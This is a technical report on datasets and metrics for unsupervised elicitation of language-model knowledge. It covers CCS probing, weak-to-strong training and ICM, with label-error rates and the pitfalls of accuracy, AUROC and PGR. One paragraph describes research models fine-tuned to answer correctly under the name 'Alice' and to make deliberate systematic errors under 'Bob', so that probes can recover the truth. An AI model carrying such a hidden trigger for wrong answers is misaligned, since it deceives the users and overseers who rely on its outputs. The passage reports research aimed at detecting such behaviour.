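*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to three moral benchmarks, including ETHICS. Like OpenAI's weak-to-strong study, it used the justice, deontology and utilitarianism parts of ETHICS, but it replaced the virtue part with the one on commonsense morality. The second benchmark, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. Some of these come from the commonsense part of ETHICS, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

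The third benchmark combines 38 human rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 statements such as "women should have the right to equal pay". Alizadeh and colleagues count an error whenever a model does not affirm a right, so a method that labelled every statement "True" would make no errors. ICM sometimes drifts towards such labelling, so its low error rate on this benchmark is weak evidence that it elicited moral knowledge.

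Wen and colleagues fitted CCS probes on three of the ICM datasets, TruthfulQA, GSM8K-verification and Alpaca, to compare probing with ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues then ran their simpler techniques on all four ICM datasets. This made the datasets a standard set within unsupervised elicitation but did not link them to weak-to-strong training.

| Dataset | Probing | Weak-to-strong training | ICM and related methods |
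|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | CCS paper | 2023 paper, OpenAI's code, EleutherAI | – |
| PIQA | CCS paper | 2023 paper, EleutherAI | – |
| Amazon polarity | CCS paper | OpenAI's code | – |
| ETHICS: justice, deontology, utilitarianism | – | 2023 paper, EleutherAI | Alizadeh and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA, GSM8K-verification, Alpaca | CCS probes by Wen and colleagues | – | Wen and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues |

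Experiments that adapt Llama 3.1 by prompting or fine-tuning without gold labels use datasets from all three lists. These are eight of the ten CCS datasets (all but IMDB and Story-Cloze), SST-2 and HellaSwag from the weak-to-strong list, and GSM8K. The researchers kept more of the original tasks, though. The model chooses among all four topics in AG-News and all fourteen categories in DBpedia-14, and it solves the GSM8K problems instead of judging a given solution. So a random guess on DBpedia-14 is right one time in fourteen, compared with one time in two in the CCS version.

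### Conversion for CCS

Sentiment datasets and BoolQ already have two possible answers, so they are easy to turn into contrast pairs. For AG-News, Burns and colleagues kept the correct topic of each article, drew one wrong topic at random and shuffled the two. For an article about a football match, choice 1 might be "Sports" and choice 2 "Business", and the contrast pair would then end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". They did the same with DBpedia-14, drawing the wrong category from the other thirteen. Drawing the wrong answer at random makes the task easier, because it is often far from the right one.

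PIQA differs because its proposed answers are whole sentences. Each half of the pairs has hundreds of different answers, so its texts share no last word whose effect CCS could remove by subtracting averages. The difference between the two texts in a pair therefore reflects everything that distinguishes the solutions, such as their length or the tools they mention, as well as which one is right.

The researchers formatted each dataset with several prompts, mostly from a collection that T0's developers had published. BoolQ has ten prompts, PIQA eleven and IMDB thirteen. QNLI has only five in the detailed list, although the main text gives eight as the minimum. By default, the researchers fitted one probe on all of a dataset's prompts together but subtracted the averages separately for each prompt. They separated the question from the answer with a line break for GPT-J, a space for T5 and a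 special separator token for DeBERTa.

One side experiment put the answer in the middle of the prompt, which first states that the following movie review expresses a positive (or negative) sentiment and then gives the review. The experiment used Amazon polarity, a dataset of product reviews, so the description "movie review" was often wrong, but CCS did about as well as with the usual prompts.

For every dataset, they drew 1,000 examples with equal numbers of each answer, except for COPA, which has only 500. Balancing the sample requires the gold labels, even though the method itself does not use them. They then put 60% of the examples into the training set and 40% into the test set, usually 600 for fitting the probe and 400 for scoring it.

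The test sets are small. Burns and colleagues put an upper bound of 0.8 percentage points on the standard error of an average over all ten datasets, using the formula 1/(2√n) with n = 3,800 test questions. The same formula gives 2.5 points for a single dataset with 400 questions and 3.5 for COPA, which has 200. The additional prompts reduce the error less than the same number of new questions would, because they repeat the same questions. A difference of two or three points between methods on BoolQ alone could easily be due to chance.

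### Conversion for weak-to-strong training

The OpenAI team converted every language dataset into a classification task with the labels 0 and 1. For some, it reused the preparation from FLAN, an earlier language model. ANLI has three answers: a text can imply a statement, contradict it or do neither. The team merged the last two, so the question became whether the text implies the statement.

Multiple-choice questions needed a larger change. The team split a question with k possible answers into k items, each containing the question and one answer, labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A science question with one right and three wrong options would become four items, three of them labeled 0. To balance the classes, the team kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question, so this example would be reduced to the right answer and one wrong one.

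After the split, the model has to classify each answer separately, whereas in an ordinary multiple-choice test it only needs to score the right option above the others. A random guess is now right half the time instead of a quarter.

PIQA, which both early papers used, shows the effect. Suppose a model gives the right solution a 0.60 probability of being correct and the wrong one 0.55. Under the splitting rule, these are two separate items, and the model labels both "correct", so its accuracy is 50%. CCS treats the two solutions as one question and averages 0.60 with 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The result is 0.525, which is above 0.5, so CCS picks the right solution and its accuracy is 100%.

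When one answer made up more than 55% of a dataset, the team also deleted random items with that answer until both answers were equally common. For example, if ANLI's three original answers were equally common, merging two of them would leave twice as many zeros as ones, and the team would delete half of the zeros. Training sets with a majority of 55% or less could stay unbalanced, but test sets always had equal numbers of both labels.

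When the team divided the data between supervisor and student, it kept the answers split from the same question on the same side. EleutherAI divided each dataset into four sets: one with gold labels for the supervisor, one with weak labels for the student, another with weak labels to decide when to stop training, and a test set with gold labels.

### Conversion for ICM

Wen and colleagues turned every task into a judgment about a claim. In TruthfulQA and GSM8K-verification, the claim is a proposed answer. The researchers wrote the claims for the other two datasets. In Alpaca, for example, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B.

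| Dataset | Training items | Test items | What one item contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 | 1,000 | A question and one of its listed answers |
| GSM8K-verification | 2,560 | 2,971 | A mathematics problem and one solution written by a language model |
| Alpaca | 2,048 | 933 | A request, two replies and a claim about which is better |

In the original GSM8K, the task is to find a number, but "verification" in the second name means that the task here is to judge several solutions a language model has already written. Wen and colleagues count a solution as correct only if both its intermediate steps and its final answer are right, and they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the steps against the reference solution. A solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning should therefore have the gold label "False". The repair rule that Shrivastava and colleagues use between rounds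 depends only on the final number, so it can contradict the gold labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues also describe the GSM8K test set as having exactly two solutions per problem, one right and one wrong. Wen and colleagues report 2,971 test items, an odd number, so the description cannot fit their test set exactly. The training set has more solutions per problem, so a consistency rule has more solutions to compare for each one.

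The prompts in the published ICM code end with a stray space, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat. Llama's vocabulary usually attaches the space to the beginning of the next word, so text that ends in a space more often continues with a number. Shrivastava and colleagues illustrate this with "The capital of France is". The model continues with "Paris" when there is no final space, but starts to give a distance in kilometres when there is one. When they removed the space from the ICM prompts, zero-shot accuracy rose slightly, and accuracy with a few randomly labelled examples rose more.

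Moral questions required new claims, and the wording of these claims partly defines the task. In the commonsense part of ETHICS, Alizadeh and colleagues follow a statement such as "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" with the claim that the action was clearly wrong. For deontology, the claim is that a reply is a reasonable exemption from a duty. For utilitarianism, it is that one of two experiences is more pleasant than the other. The utilitarianism claim is a comparison, like the Alpaca task, while the other two concern a single case. Alizadeh and colleagues report a sample of 2,024 ETHICS items in their text, but their table lists 1,024 for each of the four parts, or 4,096 in total.

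### One BoolQ question in three formats

An invented item in the style of BoolQ illustrates the differences. The passage is "Atlantic puffins breed on coastal cliffs in spring and summer and spend the rest of the year on the open ocean." The question is "do puffins live on land all year", and the gold label is "no". Wen and colleagues did not use BoolQ, so the ICM version is a guess at how they would have converted it.

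| Format | What the model reads | Correct answer | Texts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | The passage and question followed by "Yes", and again followed by "No" | The version ending in "No" is true | 20 (two for each of ten prompts) |
| Weak-to-strong training | The passage and question, with no answer | 0, meaning "no" | 1 |
| ICM | The passage, the question and the claim "Puffins live on land all year", followed by "I think this Claim is" | "False" | 1, or 2 with the opposite claim |

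In the CCS format, the model reads a finished answer. OpenAI's list of weak-to-strong datasets includes some tasks where the model must supply an answer and others where it must judge one. BoolQ needs no splitting because it already has two answers, so the model reads only the question and supplies the answer itself. PIQA is split, so the model judges a proposed answer.

To run ICM on BoolQ, an experimenter would have to choose whether to include one claim or two per question. With one claim, no two items contradict each other, so the consistency rule has nothing to check and the search depends entirely on mutual predictability. Adding the opposite claim for each question, such as "Puffins do not live on land all year", would give the rule pairs to check and guarantee that exactly half of the labels are "True". A paper could describe either version as "ICM on BoolQ", although the one-claim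 version tests only part of the algorithm.

### One TruthfulQA question in three formats

TruthfulQA raises a different difficulty, because a question can have several correct answers. Wen and colleagues give the example "What are some cities that get less rainfall than Boston?" One of the answers names San Francisco and Los Angeles, which is correct. Suppose that the question has three correct and five wrong answers in total. (These numbers are invented.)

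ICM would turn the question into up to eight items, each with one answer as its claim. The item about San Francisco and Los Angeles should get the label "True". The balance of labels depends on the rest of the dataset, and Shrivastava and colleagues describe it as roughly even in the training sets.

The 2023 list does not include TruthfulQA, but the OpenAI team's rule for multiple-choice questions would apply to it. For the Boston question, the rule would keep the three correct answers and three of the five wrong ones, giving three items labeled one and three labeled zero. All six would go into the same half of the data, so if the supervisor trained on them, the student would never be given the question. In ICM, the model can use its labels for some of the answers when it judges the others.

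Two conversions are plausible for CCS. The first ends the ICM text for each answer with either "True" or "False", which gives eight contrast pairs. The model then judges each answer separately, and the two texts in a pair differ by one word. The second follows the treatment of PIQA and pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, which gives at most three pairs if each answer appears only once. The probe could then choose between, say, San Francisco and a much wetter city by comparing them, without judging whether either answer is true by itself.

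The Boston question also does not fit the rule that Wen and colleagues state for TruthfulQA, that two different answers cannot both be true. Phoenix is drier than Boston, so an answer naming it would be correct, as is the one naming San Francisco and Los Angeles. Two different final numbers for a mathematics problem cannot both be right, and a program can compare them without knowing which is correct. In TruthfulQA, somebody has to know which answers agree, so the ICM experiments relied on the gold labels for the groups.

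## What the labels of IMDB, Amazon polarity, BoolQ and TruthfulQA record

The gold labels that researchers use to score these methods record different kinds of things. An IMDB review is labeled positive based on the score its writer gave the film, while a BoolQ answer depends on how one person read a paragraph.

| Dataset | An example item | Gold label | What decides the label | Size | Larger class |
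|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A film review that ends "I was gripped throughout" (invented) | Positive | The reviewer's score out of 10 | 50,000 labelled reviews | 50% |
| Amazon polarity | A product review with the title "Broke within a week" (invented) | Negative | The reviewer's star rating | 4 million reviews | 50% |
| BoolQ | "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?", with a passage about the one final they reached and lost | No | One annotator's reading of the passage | About 16,000 questions | 62% "yes" in the training set |
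| TruthfulQA | "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", with the answer "Nothing in particular" | True | The judgment of the dataset's creators, supported by a source | 817 questions, each with several answers | Depends on how researchers use the answers |

### Star ratings

Andrew Maas and colleagues at Stanford introduced IMDB in 2011, in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. Its labels come from the scores out of 10 that users of the IMDb website gave films with their reviews. A review with a score of 4 or lower is labelled negative, and one with a score of 7 or higher is labelled positive. The labelled data contain no reviews with a 5 or a 6, and Stanford's official *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes the rest as "highly polar". Half of the reviews are for training and half for testing. The two halves cover different films, so a classifier gains little by learning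 which titles people liked.

Amazon polarity also takes its labels from star ratings. Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Text Understanding from Scratch*, started with 34.7 million product reviews spanning 18 years. They removed duplicates and kept texts of 100 to 1,014 characters. They labeled reviews with one or two stars negative and those with four or five positive. They dropped three-star reviews because some were "not obviously negative or positive". Earlier studies had found that people agree on the polarity of random texts only about 60% to 80% of the time, and Zhang and LeCun expected clearer labels without the middle rating. The final version of their paper, *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), reports 1.8 million training reviews and 200,000 test reviews for each label.

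The even split comes from sampling. In the original collection, reviews with four or five stars outnumber those with one or two by six to one, so if three-star reviews are excluded, labeling every review positive would be right about 86% of the time.

In both datasets, the label accurately reflects the reviewer's score but only indirectly reflects what the text expresses. For example, if someone gives a film 7 out of 10 but spends the whole review complaining about the ending, the label is "positive". This matches the score, although most readers would call the text negative.

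### One reader's judgment of a passage

BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) selected searches that began with words such as "did", "is" or "can" and that had a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator first decided, without seeing the page, whether the question was clear and factual. The annotator then looked for a passage on the page with enough information to answer the question and marked the answer as "yes" or "no". The dataset excludes questions that the page did not answer. About 13,000 questions came from this process and another 3,000 from Natural Questions, an earlier Google dataset.

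The label therefore records what a reader would conclude from the passage. In fewer than 40% of the questions Clark and colleagues examined, the passage directly confirmed or denied what the question asked. The rest required some inference, occasionally from what the passage left out. For example, the label for "Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team?" is "no" because the passage describes the daughter's race at the Olympic trials and would surely have mentioned it if she had qualified.

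A reader's conclusion can also differ from an expert's. The question "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" has the label "yes" and comes with a passage about the Great Storm of 1987. The passage describes it as an extratropical cyclone, and meteorologists normally reserve "hurricane" for tropical cyclones, so a well-informed model could reasonably answer "no" and be marked wrong.

Clark and colleagues report human accuracy of 90% on BoolQ. Three of them labelled 110 questions, settled their disagreements by discussion, and compared the results with the dataset's labels, which matched in 90% of cases. The figure measures how good the dataset's labels are, so it is not an upper limit on what a careful person could score. With only 110 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 83% and 94%.

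### Literal truth

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, superstition or conspiracy theory. A base model may well repeat such errors. They tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

The true answers to each TruthfulQA question come from Wikipedia or another source and are often given in several wordings. Many of the false answers come from internet searches for common misconceptions. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?", the true answers include a cemetery in Glendale, California, and the false ones include a freezer and a grave under Disneyland.

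Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. "Libras have friendly personalities" is false by this standard, even though astrologers would accept it.

In the main version of the test, a model writes its own answer. Human judges put the answer into one of 13 categories, such as "mostly true" or "contradiction", each with a fixed score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as true. "I have no comment" gets the full score, so a model that refused every question would be rated perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues measured separately how informative the answers were. One person, who had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, gave true answers to 94% of 250 questions. This figure, which researchers often cite as the human baseline, applies to answers in a person's own words. It doesn't apply to the true-or-false judgments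 in the ICM experiments, where a model can't decline.

### Whether "positive" can be true

Burns and colleagues treat sentiment and factual questions alike because CCS needs only two mutually exclusive answers. This is reasonable, since "the sentiment of this review is positive" is a statement about a text, and it is true or false just as "cats are mammals" is. Both halves of a contrast pair also contain the same review, so a probe cannot give them opposite scores using a feature that records only how favourable the review is. It needs a feature that depends on whether the answer fits the review. Similarly, for BoolQ it needs one that depends on whether the answer fits the question and passage. Burns and colleagues also found that CCS probes transfer between unrelated tasks, and they suggest that models may represent truth in a way that does not depend on the task.

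The argument works less well for weak-to-strong training. The student's input is only the review, with no statement about its sentiment that could be true or false, so the label, 0 or 1, only names a category. The task would make just as much sense if the researchers swapped the meanings of 0 and 1 throughout the data. So even when two studies both use Amazon polarity, "positive" can be part of a true statement in one and an arbitrary code in the other.

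The requirement that the two answers exclude each other is also hard to meet with real, unfiltered questions. A mixed review is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, and some questions have no clear answer. These datasets meet the requirement largely because their creators removed the items that did not. IMDB has no reviews with middle scores, Amazon polarity has no three-star reviews, and BoolQ has no questions that its annotators found unanswerable. Lin and colleagues reworded 43 TruthfulQA questions to make them less ambiguous.

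Even the two datasets about facts use different standards of truth. Some BoolQ questions are about fiction, such as "Is the Incredible Hulk part of the avengers?", to which the natural answer is "yes". One TruthfulQA question asks for a reasonable defence against someone you suspect of being a vampire, and the true answer is that you don't need one because vampires are not real. A person can reconcile the two answers by adding "in the story" to the first question but not to the second. The questions don't state which reading the dataset's creators intended, so a model that has learned all the relevant facts can still answer under the wrong reading and be marked wrong.

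A more serious objection is that a good score on sentiment labels is weak evidence that a method can find truths people have missed, even though these labels qualify as truth labels in the logical sense that CCS requires. Eliciting latent knowledge is meant to reveal what is true even when people believe something else. With sentiment, there is hardly any room for such a difference, because the right answer depends on what the writer felt or what readers would understand. A method that finds what most people would say instead of what is true would do very well on IMDB and Amazon polarity, and probably on BoolQ, where an ordinary reader supplied the label. Of the four datasets, only TruthfulQA contains many questions on which such a method should fail, because Lin and colleagues chose them for that purpose.

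### How many labels are wrong

The best measurement of label errors in IMDB comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Reading all 25,000 test reviews would have been expensive, so they trained a classifier and selected the 1,310 reviews where it confidently disagreed with the label. Five paid workers checked each of these reviews, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them accepted it. They found 725 errors, or 2.9% of the test set.

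Most of these errors are not clear mistakes. A majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of the 725 reviews, or 0.7% of the test set. They reached no majority on the other 552, as one would expect with mixed reviews. The label may still match the reviewer's score for all 725. The study measured how often the score and the text express different sentiments. The 2.9% is a minimum, since nobody checked the reviews that the classifier did not flag.

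Northcutt and colleagues estimated an error rate of 3.9% for Amazon reviews, from a sample of 1,000 candidates. They used a different collection of reviews from Amazon polarity and removed those with two or four stars, which they considered too easy to confuse with one and five. Such reviews make up 36% of Amazon polarity, so its error rate is probably higher than 3.9%, though nobody seems to have measured it directly.

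For BoolQ, the check by Clark and colleagues gives a first estimate. Of the 11 labels they disagreed with, five were plain errors and six were debatable, which is about 5% of the sample in each case. A larger check came from IBM researchers. Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021), in *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, had several annotators answer 247 BoolQ questions without seeing the original labels. The majority agreed with the original label for 85.0% of the questions, reversed it for 6.5% and considered 19.4% unanswerable. (These categories overlap.)

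These figures probably overstate the problem, because the annotators read about 500 words around the original passage, from a different version of Wikipedia, and a longer text is more likely to support both answers. One example in the study is "Was there a year 0?" The usual calendar goes straight from 1 BC to AD 1, but astronomers count a year zero. Clark and colleagues had used short passages partly to avoid such conflicts. Still, two or more annotators gave conflicting evidence for 16.2% of the questions, so a fair number of yes-no questions seem to lack a single right answer when readers see more text.

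Lin and colleagues had an outside researcher choose between a true and a false answer for 100 TruthfulQA questions. The researcher disagreed with their judgments on 7% of the questions, and they suspected that about half of these disagreements were hasty mistakes. They estimated from this result, and from those of the person who answered questions freely, that informed readers would dispute 2% to 6% of their judgments. They doubted that this rate could fall below 0.5% for informal, everyday questions.

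### Criticism and revision of TruthfulQA

Later criticism focused on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which many researchers use because it needs no human judges. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, showed that simple rules could in theory pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. Turner also objected to some of the questions. Of the 256 he examined, 19 had answers that could depend on the date, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. Others had little to do with misconceptions. One is "What's on your mind right now?", for which the correct option is "I have no comment". A researcher who turns this into a claim for a model to label has to count "I have no comment" as a true statement.

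After seeing a draft of the criticism, TruthfulQA's creators released a new version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). Each question now has one correct and one incorrect option. They chose the incorrect option by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to resemble the correct one in length and format. Models performed similarly on the old and new versions, so Evans and colleagues consider the older results likely to be valid. They also point out that nearly all models scored higher with two options, whereas a model that exploited the extra options should have scored higher with more of them. This second argument is fairly weak, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and much less often with five. Simple features of the wording still help to separate true answers from false ones in the new version,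 according to *judging by the cover*, a project page about such clues.

The revision matters less for ICM than for ordinary multiple-choice tests, since ICM labels one answer at a time. But ICM's version includes the original answer lists, with their paraphrases, and the dated questions. Two papers that both report accuracy on TruthfulQA may be using different formats, which include free answers, the old multiple-choice options, the new pairs and single claims.

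### How hard the datasets still are

In 2019, the best model that Clark and colleagues trained scored 80.4% on BoolQ, compared with 62% for always answering "yes". In 2021, the best model on TruthfulQA gave true answers to 58% of the questions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues calculated that, if the slow improvement of one newer model family continued in a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version. They expected faster progress, and progress was indeed faster. By January 2025, Evans and colleagues thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on the new version, and the most capable models had become the most truthful. Developers now rarely publish scores on any of the four datasets, and current models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

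Evans and colleagues found, however, that base models do substantially worse on TruthfulQA than assistants that are about equally capable on other tests. Wen and colleagues likewise report that base models prompted zero-shot often did no better than guessing on their three main benchmarks, which include TruthfulQA. Researchers can therefore still use the dataset to test whether a method gets a base model to use what it knows, even though it is no longer a good measure of how much the best models know.

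Wrong labels limit how precisely it can do so. Suppose a share e of the gold labels is wrong, and a method gives the truly correct answer with probability a. If the method's errors have nothing to do with the labels' errors, the method matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

With 5% wrong labels, a perfect method scores 95%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. All scores move towards 50%, but the order of the methods stays the same. Performance gap recovered does not change, because it is a ratio of two differences. The subtraction removes the constant e, and the division removes the factor (1 − 2e).

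Label errors become a problem when a method makes the same mistakes as the labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a method that is always right scores 95%. A method that reproduces every wrong label and gets another 5% of the items wrong also scores 95%, although it is right on only 90% of them.

Northcutt and colleagues compared image classifiers on mislabeled photographs that had a clear correction. NASNet, a large network, matched the wrong label 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the much smaller ResNet-18. It also matched the corrected label less often than ResNet-18 did. This may be because the training labels contain the same kinds of mistake, and a larger network learns them better.

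Language models that have not trained on a benchmark's labels seem to behave in the opposite way. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on seven other benchmarks, one of them a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. They describe the chance that a model gives the reference answer to an item as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a now measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance rises from c for very weak models towards d for very strong ones. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models choose the reference answer less often, so they suspect that the label is wrong. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had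 wrong labels, according to a check by GPT-5.4 that combined the judgments of several strong models. The procedure needs only a record of which models got which items right, so researchers could also apply it to BoolQ or TruthfulQA.

Together, the two findings suggest that comparisons with the ceiling are biased. A model fine-tuned on gold labels can learn the annotators' habits, such as a loose use of the word "hurricane". A model that never sees gold labels has less opportunity to learn them and may lose points for correct answers. If a weak supervisor scores 85%, its student 92% and the ceiling 95%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap. But if two points of the ceiling come from such habits, the gap is only eight points and the student has recovered 88% of it. The supervisor also trained on gold labels, so it could have learned some of the habits too, which would change the correction.

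The small test sets make this worse. At an error rate of 2.9%, about 12 of the 400 IMDB questions in the CCS test set would have doubtful labels, so a three-point difference between two methods could depend entirely on those questions. If informed readers would dispute 2% to 6% of individual TruthfulQA answers, 20 to 60 of the test items in the ICM experiments would be affected. When two methods score near the ceiling, reading the items on which they disagree would probably be more useful than comparing their averages. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) supports a similar approach, in which several language models relabel a dataset and experts check only the items where the models' labels differ from the original. The more confident the models were, the more often the original label was wrong.

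### Answers that people can check

Ordinary people can check the answers in all four datasets, which matters more for this research than the datasets' errors. Northcutt and colleagues paid their workers $7.20 an hour, and for most reviews those workers needed only the text. BoolQ annotators needed a Wikipedia page. TruthfulQA is the hardest for people because its questions exploit common misconceptions, but someone with two minutes and an internet connection usually got the answer right. Lin and colleagues avoided questions that require specialized knowledge, and they warn that a model can do well on TruthfulQA without being truthful in a specialist field.

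## When two reported scores can be compared

Studies in this area report accuracy, AUROC or performance gap recovered (PGR), and the same predictions can score well on one measure and poorly on another. Accuracy is the share of test items on which a method's answer matches the gold label. It depends on a cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5, above which the method answers "true". AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, so it needs no cut-off.

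A model can have an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 1 on the same claims. Suppose it gives two true claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two false claims 0.7 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels all four "true", so half its labels are correct, but every true claim scores higher than every false one. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of each answer in the test set. Always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of about 62% on BoolQ in its original proportions and 50% on a balanced version, but an AUROC of 0.5 on both.

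PGR combines three scores:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student that does only as well as its weak supervisor and 1, or 100%, for one that reaches the ceiling. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI calculate PGR from accuracy, whereas EleutherAI uses AUROC. The two results can differ a good deal for the same models. If the supervisor, student and ceiling model have accuracies of 70%, 75% and 85%, PGR is 33%. The same three models could have AUROCs of 0.78, 0.88 and 0.92, which give a PGR of 71%. This would happen if the student ranked the items well but put the cut-off in the wrong place.

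Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, use the name PGR for a third quantity. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". Their gap runs from the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's labels to that of a probe fitted to the correct labels in Alice's prompts. Their best method, fitted only to Alice's easy questions, recovered 75% of this gap on Bob's hard questions. This PGR measures how far a probe moves from a model's trained errors towards the truth. It involves no weak supervisor, so it is not comparable with a PGR from weak-to-strong training.

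### Small gaps

PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling is 72% and the student scores 69.8%, PGR is −0.2 / 2 = −0.10. With a ceiling of 90%, the same loss of 0.2 points would give −0.01. On a test set of 1,000 questions, 0.2 points is two questions, and three more correct answers would raise PGR from −0.10 to 0.05.

The usual sampling error makes this worse. At 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points. Dividing by the gap turns that into about 7 percentage points of PGR when the gap is 20 points, and about 72 when the gap is 2 points. (The three models answer the same questions and so share some of their luck, which makes the real noise smaller.)

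Something like this happens in published results. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from several collections of human preferences. Three of their students beat their supervisors by almost exactly the same amount:

| Supervisor and student | Preference data | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gap implied by the figures (points) | PGR |
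|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 8B | HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 5.3 | 32.2% |
| Llama 1B and 8B | UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 2.4 | 73.4% |
| Qwen 1.7B and 8B, with the confidence loss | Anthropic Helpful | 1.72 | 0.26 | 661.5% |

Le and colleagues' most extreme positive values of performance gap recovered (PGR) come from PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gap was only about 0.08 points. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on that dataset but scored 0.39 points below its supervisor on a different harmlessness dataset. Le and colleagues warn about the ratio and report the raw gains next to it, which seems the better practice.

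A ceiling can also score below the supervisor, which reverses the sign of PGR. With a supervisor at 70%, a ceiling at 69.5% and a student at 69%, PGR is 200%, even though the student scores lowest.

A single dataset with almost no gap between floor and ceiling can distort an average PGR. On a dataset about authors, Mallen and colleagues found a floor and a ceiling that both round to an AUROC of 0.64, and CCS got a PGR of −14.59. The plain mean of CCS's PGRs on the eleven datasets in their results table would be about −1.46. They instead average the AUROCs before taking the ratio, which gives 0.54. The OpenAI team takes the median PGR over its datasets, while EleutherAI leaves out the four datasets on which every model was almost perfect. These are all reasonable choices, but they mean that "average PGR" is not the same statistic in each paper.

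### One BoolQ task with two supervisors

Even when the gap is wide, a PGR describes a particular pair of models. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same student, Qwen-14B, on BoolQ with labels from two supervisors. Each student cell gives accuracy, then PGR.

| | GPT-2 as supervisor | Qwen-1.8B as supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.91% | 78.92% |
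| Student, plain fine-tuning | 65.89% (PGR 3.92%) | 80.85% (PGR 17.56%) |
| Student, auxiliary confidence loss | 62.22% (PGR −10.76%) | 82.53% (PGR 32.85%) |
| Student, selective training | 68.64% (PGR 14.92%) | 83.39% (PGR 40.67%) |
| Ceiling | 89.91% | 89.91% |

The gaps are 25 and 11 points, so a tiny denominator can't explain the negative value. With GPT-2's labels, the student trained with the confidence loss scored 2.7 points below its supervisor. The confidence loss does worse than plain fine-tuning in the first column and better in the second, so a reader who saw only one column would draw the wrong general conclusion about it.

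This is also the reverse of what the OpenAI team found, where the confidence loss helped most when the supervisor was far weaker than the student. One possible reason is that GPT-2 learned almost nothing about BoolQ. Lang and colleagues describe balancing the answers only for multiple-choice datasets. If their BoolQ test set kept its original proportions of "yes" and "no" answers, a student that scores 62.22% might be doing little more than always answering "yes".

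On SciQ, the set of science questions, the two students trained with the confidence loss had nearly the same PGR but different accuracies. The student trained on GPT-2's labels had a PGR of 60.98% and an accuracy of 82.2%, while the one trained on Qwen-1.8B's labels had a PGR of 59.38% and an accuracy of 89.5%. The first student's PGR was slightly higher, even though it got many more questions wrong, because its supervisor was much worse. PGR is suitable for measuring how much a student improves on its labels, but accuracy is more useful to someone who needs correct answers.

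The selective method in the table also used gold labels from another dataset, ARC, which the other methods did not. Lang and colleagues used these labels to train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. Where that probability is high, the student trains on its own answer, and elsewhere it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the selective method's accuracy on BoolQ was only 0.06 percentage points higher than that of the best competing loss function.

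### Three different ceilings

The ceiling is always a result obtained with gold labels, but the three lines of work obtain it in different ways.

| Line of work | How researchers obtain the ceiling | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | They fit logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the activations for both halves of each contrast pair | How well a linear rule can read the answer from an unchanged model |
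| Weak-to-strong training | They fine-tune the strong model | How well the model does after training has adapted it to the task |
| ICM | They fill the prompt with labelled examples or fine-tune the model | How well the model does with a similar number of correctly labelled examples |

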